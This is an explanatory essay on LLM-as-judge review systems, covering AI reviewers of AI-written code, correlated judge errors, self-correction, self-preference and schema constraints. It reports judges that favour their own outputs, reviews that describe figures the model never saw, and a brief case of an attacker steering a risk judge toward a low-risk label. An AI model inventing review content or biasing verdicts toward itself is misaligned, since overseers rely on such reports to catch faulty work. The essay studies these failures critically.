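# Can the design of an LLM review system make its verdicts trustworthy, or must outputs be checked independently?

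## The question, the two positions and the terms they use

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are now used to review work as well as produce it. They read computer code, scientific papers, mathematical proofs and other models' answers, and return a score, a list of faults or a decision to accept or reject. People who build such reviewers disagree about what would make the verdicts trustworthy. Some focus on how the reviewing system is designed, for example by giving models separate roles, having them vote or debate, or setting rules in ordinary code. Others hold that a verdict deserves trust only to the extent that something other than a model has checked the work.

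Software gives the plainest case. A model writes a change to a program. A second model reads the change and approves it. The change now waits as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge new code into a project's shared copy, and someone must decide whether to merge it. (Or someone decided months ago that the second model's approval would be enough, which is the same decision made once for thousands of changes.)

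AI systems now routinely review code that AI wrote. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened on the code-sharing site GitHub, in projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks). About 61% got no review at all. Of the rest, 59% had only AI reviewers and 10% had only human ones. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports 497 changes in four weeks that Claude wrote and the company's own AI system then reviewed, approved and shipped. According to *When AI builds itself*, from Claude's maker Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company as of May 2026, and an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge.

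### Terms

The generator is the model or person that produced the work. The LLM judge, or reviewer, is the model that scores, accepts, rejects or criticises it. A judge makes a false accept when it passes wrong work and a false reject when it refuses correct work, and designers can reduce one kind of error by allowing more of the other. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, describe a judge at the web-hosting company Vercel that labels each pull request high-risk or low-risk. Low-risk changes can merge without a human reviewer. The company tuned the judge towards false "high" labels because each one leads to one needless review, while a false "low" ships risky code that nobody has read.

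Architecture means everything designers arrange around the models: roles, the order of steps, what each model sees, rules in code, votes and debates. A code boundary, one part of the architecture, is a limit on a model's input, output or effects that ordinary software enforces whatever the model produces. For example, Vercel's judge has no tools and can return only those two labels. A rule in code also sends any change that touches 100 or more files to a person, whatever label the judge gives it.

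An anchor is what a verdict finally rests on. It may be a model's opinion, a fixed rule, the result of running the code, a proof, a measurement or a human label. Independent verification means checking outputs against an anchor whose errors do not come from the same source as the model's. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, holds that a second LLM's answer is external to the first model but not independent of it, because both come from the same kind of error-producing process. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, treats independence as an empirical question, asking whether models from different developers make less correlated errors. This seems the better approach, because independence comes in degrees and can be measured, whereas Yin rules it out by definition.

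An anchor, such as the execution result from a test suite, can also look more independent than it is. Suppose one model misreads the specification (the statement of what the program should do) and writes both the code and the tests from that misreading. The code and tests then agree, but both are wrong. This example holds up even though its source, TechRadar's *AI can't mark its own homework*, is an opinion piece by the head of a software-testing vendor, who has an interest in the conclusion.

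### What "trust" can mean

Anthropic wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which introduced its multi-agent code reviewer, that it had needed "a reviewer we could trust on every PR". That phrase could mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement about LLM judges comes from people using different meanings.

"Trustworthy" could mean that a particular verdict is right. Someone reviewing a pull request wants that, along with reasons for the verdict. In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that most reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests, and that reviewers look for credible validation and a human who is accountable for the change. Vercel's judge must quote lines from the change and give a rationale before it gives the label. A reader can check the quotes against the change, but the rationale is itself model output.

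"Trustworthy" could mean that the judge is right at a known rate. At Vercel, 671 low-risk changes skipped review and the company reverted none of them, so the 95% confidence interval for the revert rate extends up to 0.6%. It reverted two of the 513 low-risk changes that people did review. This is good evidence that human review of those changes was preventing very few reverts. It is much weaker evidence that the judge can find bugs, because the judge rated the risk of each change rather than whether the code worked, and a bug that nobody notices doesn't lead to a revert. Anthropic tested bug-finding more directly by looking back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, and found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them. Those bugs were probably harder to catch than average, because they had all reached production under the old process.

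"Trustworthy" could also mean that a wrong verdict can do only limited harm. Code boundaries serve this purpose. Phamous and colleagues say the worst a successful attack on their judge could do is let one low-risk change merge without review. That understates the risk a little, since an attacker would try to get a risky change labelled low-risk. But the rules about protected files and untrusted authors would still apply, and the judge has no means to do anything else.

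A judge can have one of these properties without another. One that decides at random may be harmless if the boundary around it is strict enough. Knowing that a judge is right 99% of the time, however, does not let anyone identify which 1% of its verdicts are wrong.

### The argument from architecture

In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) state this position confidently. They work at Isotopes AI and describe its system, in which more than 50 model-based agents plan, execute and criticise data analysis, and any critic can veto a result. They write that reliability comes "through careful orchestration of imperfect" components. Other designers share the premises behind that claim, which are roughly as follows.

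1. Independent misses multiply down. If each reviewer misses a fifth of the errors, and the misses have nothing to do with each other, two reviewers together miss a twenty-fifth. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues borrow the "Swiss cheese" picture from accident research: every layer has holes, and the designer's job is to keep the holes from lining up.
2. Checking is often easier than producing. A reader can follow a proof that they could never have found. A reviewer can also have a narrower task than the author and spend longer on it. Intercom's reviewer flagged a one-line change of wording, and the engineers took the flag for a mistake until they saw that the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code.
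3. Opponents expose each other's mistakes. A judge that hears only the defence of an answer has little to go on. *When does debate help a weak judge* compares that arrangement with one in which a critic decides for itself whether to agree with the answer and then argues its side, on the premise that the critic adds an independent signal.
4. Much work has no outside check. No program can establish that an essay is fair or that a design will age well. The alternative to a model's judgment there is a person's, and people are fallible too: over half of the approvals at Vercel had come without a single comment.

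*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the boldest result on this side. Its system solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves disks between pegs, over more than a million moves. It gave each move to a separate model call and took repeated votes until one candidate move led by a set margin. Small, cheap models were enough. The method depends on the samples being independent and on the right move being likelier than any wrong one. The designers discard malformed answers partly because such answers signal correlated errors, so they clearly don't take independence for granted. These conditions are reasonable for one move of a known puzzle. For a subtle bug that most models overlook, the likeliest answer may well be "looks fine", and more votes would then strengthen the wrong verdict.

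The fourth premise supports a weaker conclusion than the people who use it want. If no outside check exists, model review may be the best method available, but we still wouldn't know how good it is.

### The argument from verification

1. Models share errors. They learn from overlapping data by similar methods. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges carried the information of about 2.2 independent ones, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gets about 3.5 from ten.
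2. Rearranging opinions adds no evidence. If nothing in the arrangement runs the code, opens the cited document or measures anything, the final verdict can draw only on the submitted text and on what the models absorbed in training.
3. Nobody can know that an arrangement works without comparing its verdicts with the truth. Agreement, confidence and well-written rationales are all things that a wrong panel can produce.

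The second premise is too strong as stated. A reviewer who finds a contradiction between page 2 and page 9 of a proof has added something valuable without observing anything outside the text. In mathematics and much code, the work itself contains the evidence, and the difficulty is seeing it. The premise does hold for questions about the world, such as whether a cited study exists or a drug dose is safe, because a model that cannot check has only its training to rely on.

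The third premise is the hardest to reject, and it applies even to the successes of architecture. Anyone can confirm that the million moves were right because the puzzle has a known solution. But the premise requires less checking than the position's slogan does. Someone can learn a judge's error rate by comparing a sample of its verdicts with the truth, while being sure of each output requires checking every one. A person could accept the premise in full and still let a panel of models with a well-measured error rate decide most cases alone.

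### The layered position

Many practitioners combine the two positions. They would first run fixed rules on questions with exact answers, such as whether the tests pass, whether a quoted sentence occurs in the cited document, or whether a change touches the payment code. Models would then handle questions that need interpretation, with a narrower question and better evidence. People would decide the cases where a mistake would have serious consequences. *VReAct* (2026) defines its terms in a similar way. It reserves the word "judge" for a model call that answers one question no mechanical check can settle, and it derives the judge's authority from the controlling software, without assuming that the model is reliable. *Feedback, Verification, and Trust*, a teaching text on AI-assisted design, describes the last stage, in which an independent authority must be able to reject a result and human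 involvement increases with how serious an error would be.

Fixed rules are better at showing that work is faulty than that it is sound. A rule that is triggered gives an exact reason that anyone can inspect, but work that triggers no rule has only avoided the faults someone thought to write down, and a fabricated claim with tidy formatting can easily do that. A layered system therefore needs a third verdict, "unresolved", beside "accept" and "reject", and must send unresolved cases on for further review instead of passing them by default.

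A layered system also needs a way to sort cases by risk, and a model often does the sorting. Vercel's judge labels 92% of security changes high-risk. The other 8% take the low-risk path unless a rule in code stops them. The layers therefore reduce reliance on a model's judgment, but a risky change that the model wrongly labels low-risk can still bypass the layers above the sorting step.

*What I Learned Building a Correctness-Gated Multi-Agent Workflow for Research* (2026) shows that the two positions can be combined in practice. Models from three vendors review every change the author makes, because "no single model catches everything". For theorem proving, the author relies on Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and holds that no amount of model confidence can replace it.

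### One thousand outputs

How far we can rely on the model layers depends on how many of the first reviewer's missed errors a second reviewer catches, and that can vary widely. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and the first reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones, so 20 pass. A second reviewer also catches 80% when working alone. If $q$ is the chance that it misses an error the first has missed, then $20q$ wrong outputs still pass. The value of $q$ is $0.2 + 0.8\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses.

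| How the two reviewers' misses relate | Wrong outputs that pass both |
|---|---|
| No misses in common ($\varphi = -0.25$) | 0 |
| Independent ($\varphi = 0$) | 4 |
| Correlated at 0.39 | about 10 |
| Identical ($\varphi = 1$) | 20 |

The two positions disagree largely about which row describes real reviewers. Designers who give reviewers different specialities hope their errors will overlap less than independent errors would, as in the top row. Sceptics fear the bottom row, where a second reviewer costs money and catches nothing extra. The value 0.39 is the average correlation between two judges' errors in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. It comes from a different task, so it only suggests that real reviewers may fall between the top and bottom rows. Giving a second reviewer a veto can also mean rejecting more correct outputs. If each reviewer rejects 5% of the 900 correct outputs, one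 reviewer makes 45 false rejects, and two independent ones make about 88.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues attempt this multiplication with real figures from 522 sessions. Critics intervened in 392 of them, and the first group of critics resolved 344, leaving 48. A last critic caught 7 of those, and users rejected the remaining 41. The researchers multiply the rates for the three stages, 0.75 × 0.122 × 0.854, to get 0.078, and note that this matches the 7.9% of sessions that users rejected. They call independence between the layers an approximation. But the three factors are 392/522, 48/392 and 41/48, so their product reduces to 41/522, the rejection rate itself. The figures would match however strongly the critics' errors were correlated, so the match cannot help anyone decide which row of the table applies.

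The verdicts alone cannot settle it either. Suppose the first reviewer in the example makes no false rejects and passes 920 outputs, and the second passes all 920 as well. There may have been no errors left to catch, or the second reviewer may have missed every error the first one missed. To find out which, someone has to check by other means whether any of the 920 are wrong.

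## A single model as reviewer: its own work, a fresh session, a different model

Researchers can test a reviewer in advance on work whose faults they already know. They plant errors in a document, or set questions with known answers, and count what the reviewer catches. Even in the simplest case, where a single model reviews a single piece of work, the results depend a good deal on who wrote the work and what else is in the model's context.

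### How a judge reaches a verdict

An LLM produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A verdict is a piece of such text. In the barest set-up the judge reads a question and two answers, A and B, and replies with a letter. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, use the probability behind the letter, and define the judge's preference for A as

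$$s_J(x, A, B) = P_J(\text{vote} = A \mid x, A, B)$$

where $x$ is the question. A judge at 0.51 and a judge at 0.98 both reply "A", so the letter alone hides a lot. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, did something similar for single texts: they asked for a grade from one to five and averaged the five possible grades, weighting each by its probability.

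Working judges usually get longer instructions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton gives the judge a short explanation and descriptions of five possible grades, then asks it to grade how well the ideas connect, giving reasons before the grade. All four models under test averaged between 4.84 and 4.89 out of 5 for coherence, and all four got 5.00 for relevance. Overton then added three lines telling the judge to be harsh but fair. The coherence averages dropped to between 3.63 and 4.50, and gpt-oss, which was also the judge, went from level with the others to clearly last. Three lines of instruction shouldn't change which model looks worst, but they did here. This was an informal test on 400 items with no answer key, so it can't show which set of grades was more accurate.

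This procedure doesn't force the model to check anything. A reviewer that compares the abstract with the results table can return the same sentence as one that just writes what reviews usually contain.

### Order, length and deference

A judge that compared two texts purely on merit would make the same choice if their order were swapped. Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order of pairs of news summaries and found that GPT-4's choice reversed 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%. A judge that always picked the first text would reverse 100% of the time, so Llama 2 was close to useless at this task. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and average the results. This cancels the preference for a position, but a judge that always picks the first text would then score every pair as a tie, which doesn't show which text is better.

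Those models are old now, but length still mattered in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had eight models current in 2026 each rank all eight models' answers to medical questions, and shuffled the order for every judgment. Doubling the length of an answer was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking. Longer medical answers may simply be better, but the paper also cites an experiment in which long responses kept their high scores after researchers had paired them with unrelated questions, and it's hard to see what merit a judge could have found in those. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which concerns judges that can read images, also lists order and length among the known preferences. More generally, content irrelevant to the quality of a piece of work can sway a judge's verdict.

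Judges also defer to what they have just read. Song describes an earlier pilot with three stages, a worker, a verifier and a director, in which the later stages could see the earlier ones' conclusions and only agreed with them. Deference can also lead a model to find a fault when the prompt hints that something is wrong, which matters a lot when a model reviews its own work.

### Asking a model to correct its own answer

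In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their own answer, and then answer again using the review. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math word problems, two rounds lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.9% to 74.7% and GPT-4's from 95.5% to 89.0%. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one round lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options in that test tend to look relevant, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to look for problems was enough to make it switch to one of them.

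Other researchers had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced those gains to the answer key: the experimenters had stopped the loop as soon as the model was right, so the model never got a chance to spoil a correct answer. With that help GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% on the word problems and 89.7% on the multiple-choice test. A real reviewer doesn't have the key. (On a multiple-choice question, being told "wrong" also rules out an option, so part of the gain may have come from plain elimination.)

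Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, ran similar tests on newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and several Geminis. Pooled across the models, a second look raised scores on every benchmark. The large gains came on SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values are hard to find but can be checked by substitution. On these problems, the second look removed about 66% of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

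Models gain much less from reviewing their own work when checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.56% and changed 9.32% from right to wrong. About a fifth of its answers flipped between right and wrong, for a net gain of roughly one percentage point. In a word game with no single right move, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse as a result.

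The flat 2023 claim that models can't correct themselves no longer holds, but the explanation behind it does. Huang and colleagues thought that models failed because they couldn't tell their right answers from their wrong ones, and the newer gains appear where that is easy. Stav and colleagues had two LLMs rate how checkable each BBEH subtask was, and the ratings correlated with the gain from self-correction at 0.65. But Stav and colleagues didn't test whether the same effort spent on fresh attempts would have done as well, a comparison Huang and colleagues had insisted on, so some of the gain may just come from having two tries. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports gains with and without outside resources, and steadier ones with them.

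### Preferring its own text

Suppose the model doesn't revise its answer but grades it against someone else's. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 all favoured their own news summaries over those of other models and of people. They also found that GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When they trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing better, the preference grew in proportion, which suggested that models prefer their text because they recognise it. ("Own" here means only that the same model wrote the text and judged it. Panickssery and colleagues make no claim that a model has a notion of itself.)

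The trouble is that a model which prefers its own answer may be right. Roytburg and colleagues set out the bookkeeping. Let $a$ be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is the better one, $u$ the average probability it gives its own answer when that answer is worse, and $v$ the same probability when it is better. Then

$$\text{bias} = (1-a)\,u - a\,(1-v)$$

The first term is the share of cases where the judge wrongly favours its own output, and the second is the share where it wrongly fails to. With $a = 0.6$, $u = 0.4$ and $v = 0.9$, the judge favours its own output in 70% of cases when it should do so in 60%, so its bias is 0.10.

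Most studies took a high $u$ as evidence of favouritism. Roytburg and colleagues point out another explanation. $u$ only counts cases the model got wrong, so the questions are probably hard for it, and it may be voting almost at random when it judges them. Random voting would pick its own wrong answer about half the time. To separate the two explanations, they kept the judge, the question and the competing answer the same, but replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge votes for that answer just as often, it is guessing rather than favouring its own work.

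Most of the measured self-preference came from guessing. Over 37,448 comparisons, only about 10% of it exceeded what this control produced. On the news summaries from the 2024 work, the preference reversed, and GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries about 18 to 23 percentage points less support than it gave other models' inferior summaries. That reversal should be treated with some caution because the samples were small (59 and 104 cases) and GPT-5 determined which summary counted as better. A real self-preference remained elsewhere, particularly in larger models. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers to competition mathematics problems 20 points more support than it gave other models' wrong answers.

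Ansari and colleagues instead fixed the answer and changed the judge. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank from the other seven. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average.

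The size of this preference varied widely. GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own answers 2.94 places higher than the other judges did (the reported figures imply average ranks of about 1.7 and 4.7). Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers 0.97 places higher, which was nearly the most it could, because the other judges already ranked them at about 2.0. The measure can therefore show that a preference exists, but it is poor for comparing how biased two judges are.

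The self-preference apparently comes from the text rather than the name on it. When Ansari and colleagues told the judges which model had written each answer, the average preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the grading criteria hardly changed it either. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections from a shared list of story constraints, which carry no writing style, and the self-preference disappeared in blind judging. But labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. It therefore makes sense to hide authorship from a judge, though most of the preference is likely to remain.

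These results are more compatible than they appear, because a model that writes and judges by the same standards will rank its own work higher than others do, even if it doesn't recognise the work as its own. Physicians also haven't finished reviewing the medical answers, so in some cases the lone judge may be right and the other seven wrong. The cause hardly matters to a hospital choosing between models, because using GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge would still favour GPT-5.6 Sol.

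Using a related model as the judge doesn't necessarily help either. Judges in the medical study ranked answers from their own developer's two models 1.27 places higher than other judges did, although that average includes each model's judgments of itself. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a finding that judges favour models that merely behave like them. Not every judge favours its relatives, though. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Gemma and Llama judges raised the win rates of their smaller relatives by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while the Qwen judge lowered its relative's by 2.8.

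### Reviewing manuscripts without checking them

A judge that shows no favouritism can still miss errors. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) tested this by having two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Anyone can download these models, and both can read figures as well as text. Their training data ended before the conference's submission deadline.

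Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers. For example, an abstract claims a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results still report 2.25, or the text says that accuracy falls with depth while the tables show it rising. Other errors misdescribe a figure. The contradicting evidence stayed in the paper, so a reviewer could find each error by comparing one part with another, without outside knowledge. A model got credit for finding an error only if its review correctly identified both the location and the problem.

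When given an ordinary request for a review, the models found 12.1% of the errors. Adding an instruction to cross-check (compare the abstract's numbers with the tables, and claims about figures with the images) raised that to 22.2%. The instruction is easy to add and worth including, but the models still missed 78% of the errors. Detection rates also leave out false alarms, so they don't show how many correct passages the models flagged when told to cross-check.

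The two models missed different errors. Given only the text, Pixtral-Large caught 36% of the contradictory numbers and Qwen caught 1%, but neither caught any reversed trends. When the models also received the figures, they caught fewer errors and gave higher scores. Half of the reviews written from text alone described figures the model had never received. This is probably the clearest sign of a model writing what a review normally contains instead of reporting what it has read.

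The models' scores also barely distinguished weak papers from strong ones. Human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 to the clear rejections, 5.4 to the borderline papers and 6.8 to the clear acceptances. The models, which read only the text, gave each group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. Alharbi then had Qwen act as editor, giving it the paper and both reviews. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, the same rate as a rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6. Because the group averages were about 7, that rule must have accepted most of the papers.

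Attaching prestigious or obscure affiliations to the papers changed neither the scores nor the detection rates. A single score can therefore be unaffected by affiliation and still carry almost no information about the paper.

The 12% may not generalise far. Both models were well over a year old at the time of the audit, in August 2026. Pixtral-Large proposed the errors, reviewed the papers and decided whether each review had found the errors, although Alharbi rechecked 63 of those decisions by hand and agreed with 92.1%. No human reviewers looked for the same planted errors, so we don't know how many they would have caught. However, *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour in different models. Four LLMs reviewed assurance cases, the structured arguments that engineers submit to show that a system is safe. The models found some real problems, but they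 also invented some and made comments too generic to use. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to refine the reviews.

### A fresh session and a different model

If a model tends to go along with its own text and with the conversation around it, there are two obvious remedies: clear the conversation, or bring in another model. Song compares them directly. The study distinguishes four kinds of independence between a reviewer and the generator:

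- Context independence: the reviewer hasn't seen the conversation that produced the work.
- Temporal independence: it reviews the work once, with no memory of earlier rounds.
- Structural independence: it doesn't work as the generator's subordinate.
- Model independence: it is a different model, usually from another developer.

Information restriction is a separate setting in which the reviewer doesn't see the original request and so has to judge the work on its own merits.

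According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 30 artifacts, all in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contains five planted errors, for a total of 150: a wrong fact, an internal contradiction, a neglected circumstance of use, a missing way to recover from failure and a missing function. Each of the ten reviewing conditions was run three times on every artifact, for a total of 900 sessions. A program matched reported faults to the planted errors by location and keywords.

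In the table below, recall is the share of planted errors that a review found, precision is the share of reported faults that matched a planted error, and F1 combines the two. Song computes all three for each session, then averages them across sessions.

| Reviewer | What it saw | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | request and work | 32.3% | 28.6% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | work only | 32.1% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
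| Gemini 2.5 Pro | work only | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.3% |
| Claude, fresh session | work only | 28.6% | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| Claude, same session | whole conversation | 27.1% | 26.2% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | work only | 27.0% | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | request and work | 26.8% | 30.6% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | request and work | 24.0% | 35.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude, sub-agent in a new session | request and work | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.8% |
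| Claude, same session, second pass | whole conversation | 21.7% | 21.0% | 22.7% |

The fresh session beat self-review by 1.5 points, which isn't statistically significant. It found slightly fewer of the planted errors but made up for that with fewer unmatched reports. GPT-5.4 beat the fresh session by a larger margin, but that difference isn't significant either. The only condition that differed reliably from the fresh session was worse. In that condition's second pass, Song thanked the model, told it that it might have missed something, and asked it to look again. Recall and precision both fell. The deference described earlier seems a natural explanation, since a model told that it might have missed something can always come up with something.

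Withholding the request raised F1 by 2.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did not change GPT-5.4's score. Song didn't test these differences for significance, and the gain for Flash shrinks to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing.

Song audited the records before the analysis and left out 44 of the 900 sessions. Fourteen were the failed calls to the outside models, which had crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output. The other 30 were one complete run of self-review. In that run, 92% of the reported faults appeared word for word in the script that had written the files, so Song couldn't confirm that they were a model's unedited output. Excluding the run was surely right, but it affects the result. With every session included, self-review scores 24.5%, and the advantage of a fresh session looks nearly three times as large (with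 an uncorrected p-value of 0.021 instead of 0.26). The remaining Claude sessions also have no raw output to check against.

Song then compared pairs of reviews, either one from Claude and one from GPT-5.4 or both from Claude. In the first run, the fresh Claude session matched 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4, seeing only the work, matched 64. They shared 35, so together they covered 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh Claude sessions together covered 64, or 42.7%. The difference of 14 points is significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 22.0. Claude matched only 37 and 29 errors in the other two runs, but mixed pairs still covered more than Claude-only pairs. Across all three runs, mixed pairs covered between 44.7% and 56.7%, and Claude-only pairs between 30.0% and 42.7%.

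The mixed pair may have found more errors simply because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer here. One GPT-5.4 review matched 64 errors, as many as two Claude reviews combined, and swapping a weaker reviewer for a stronger one would raise coverage even if the two had identical blind spots. A fairer test compares the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 artifacts where Song could do this, the mixed pair covered 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair covered 76. That gap of 4.1 points could easily be chance (the interval runs from −2.1 to 10.3), so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from using a different model or a better one. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also a different model and scored no better than self-review, which suggests that being different isn't enough.

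Using a different model as reviewer probably has some effect on which errors are found. On average, two fresh Claude sessions shared 52% of the errors that either had found, compared with 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4 and 37% for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of that gap could come from the reviewers finding different numbers of errors. Results also varied with the kind of work. On tutorials, all six non-Claude conditions scored above all four Claude conditions, but on code, the fresh Claude session scored highest, with 40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4. Song didn't test these breakdowns for statistical significance.

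The reviewers' errors are still not independent. In the headline pair, the two reviews together caught 85 of the 150 errors and missed 65. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have caught about 96. The correlation between their misses is about 0.31, not far from the 0.39 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. An outside reviewer also makes mistakes of its own. Using a keyword search, Song attributed 187 of the outside models' 1,995 false reports to the reviewer's own training. In 136 of those, the reviewer had said that one of the generator's tools or features did not exist.

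The study has several limitations, though Song deserves credit for disclosing them all. Song is the sole author, and the three earlier preprints that supplied the artifacts and the Claude sessions have had no peer review. Claude wrote the artifacts, planted the errors, carried out the same-model reviews and wrote the analysis scripts. Nobody audited the matching program by hand. It can count a report as correct when the report merely points at the right line, and it counts a report of a genuine but unplanted fault as false. It may also have missed errors that Claude found, because it looked for Korean keywords while 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English. This mismatch could account for some of the mixed pair's advantage.

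A fairer design would have each model write some of the work, so that every reviewer judged both its own work and another model's. Song partially attempted this with published outputs from ReaLMistake, an older collection of model errors, in which GPT-4 and Llama 2 had each reviewed their own answers and Claude 3 Opus had reviewed both. Across 900 answers, a pair of reviews from different models found 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty answers than two reviews from the same model, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. The reviewers were models from early 2024 that only marked whole answers as right or wrong, so Song treats this result as neither confirming nor contradicting the main one.

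## Code boundaries: what ordinary software can enforce around a model

The reviewers in Song's and Alharbi's experiments could write almost anything. Ordinary software can remove much of that freedom by forcing a reply into a fixed format, looking up whatever it cites, limiting what the reviewer may do, and blocking the next step until some condition holds. Instructions in a prompt can't guarantee any of this. But these code boundaries mostly control a verdict's form or effect, and users also want to know whether the verdict is true.

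### A wrong verdict that passes every check

Suppose an online shop ships orders of 50 euros or more for free. Someone submits a 40-line change in which line 18 reads `if total > 50`, so a customer who spends exactly 50 euros still pays for shipping. A model reviewing the change must reply with "pass" or "fail", the number of the line that decided the verdict, and a one-sentence reason. It returns "pass", line 18, "free shipping starts at the correct amount".

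Code then checks the reply and finds that the format is valid, the verdict is one of the two permitted words, and line 18 exists. The designer could also require an exact copy of the line and compare it with the file, but that check would pass too, even though the bug is still there.

The opposite verdict, "Fail, line 18", would have satisfied the same checks. Only one of the two verdicts can be right, so the checks can't establish which. Any boundary can be tested this way, by reversing the verdict and seeing whether it is still accepted. The checks are still useful because code can discard a reply that is certainly faulty, such as one that cites line 900 of a 40-line change, with very little computation. But to catch the actual bug, the system would have to run the function on an order of exactly 50 euros.

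### Schemas and constrained decoding

A schema is a machine-readable description of the permitted format, which lists the fields a reply must contain and the type of value each can hold. Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model writes. Before each token, the software works out the set $V$ of tokens that could still lead to a valid reply, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest:

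$$P'(t) = \frac{P(t)}{\sum_{u \in V} P(u)} \quad \text{for } t \in V$$

A schema that allows only "pass" and "fail" can hide a reviewer's doubt. Suppose that, without the schema, a reviewer would begin with "I can't tell" with probability 0.97, "pass" with 0.02 and "fail" with 0.01. With the schema, the probability of "pass" rises to two thirds, and the reader sees only an ordinary verdict. Allowing "unresolved" as a third value is an easy improvement. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* similarly warns that the model may fill the fields with invented values if the input has nothing to do with the schema. The guide also explains that fields are generated in the order the schema lists them, so if the verdict is listed first, the model gives it before writing any reasons.

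Constrained decoding is effective at enforcing format. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, ran five small models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, the share of replies that fitted the schema ranged from 78.6% to 100% across the models. With constraints, every reply fitted. Content also improved where the mistake was really one of format. Two models that had written receipt prices as text instead of numbers went from zero to full marks on that task when constrained.

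The schema did not help when a model misunderstood the task. One task called for a web search and an email, but the smallest model only ever requested the search. Its reply was still valid because the schema required at least one request, not both. Another model requested both and got full marks, even though its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Fourteen hand-made tasks are a small sample, but larger comparisons had similar results. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that adding a schema changed the accuracy of a model's requests to software tools by 0.0 percentage points when the requests already had a valid format. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), Singh, Khurdula and colleagues had 21 models extract facts into a given schema. GPT-5.4's replies fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only about 80% of its values were right, and 47% of its replies were entirely correct.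 The exact figures deserve less weight than the gap between fitting the schema and being right, because the scoring is strict ("United States" counts as wrong if the key has "American") and the company behind the benchmark ranks its own model in it.

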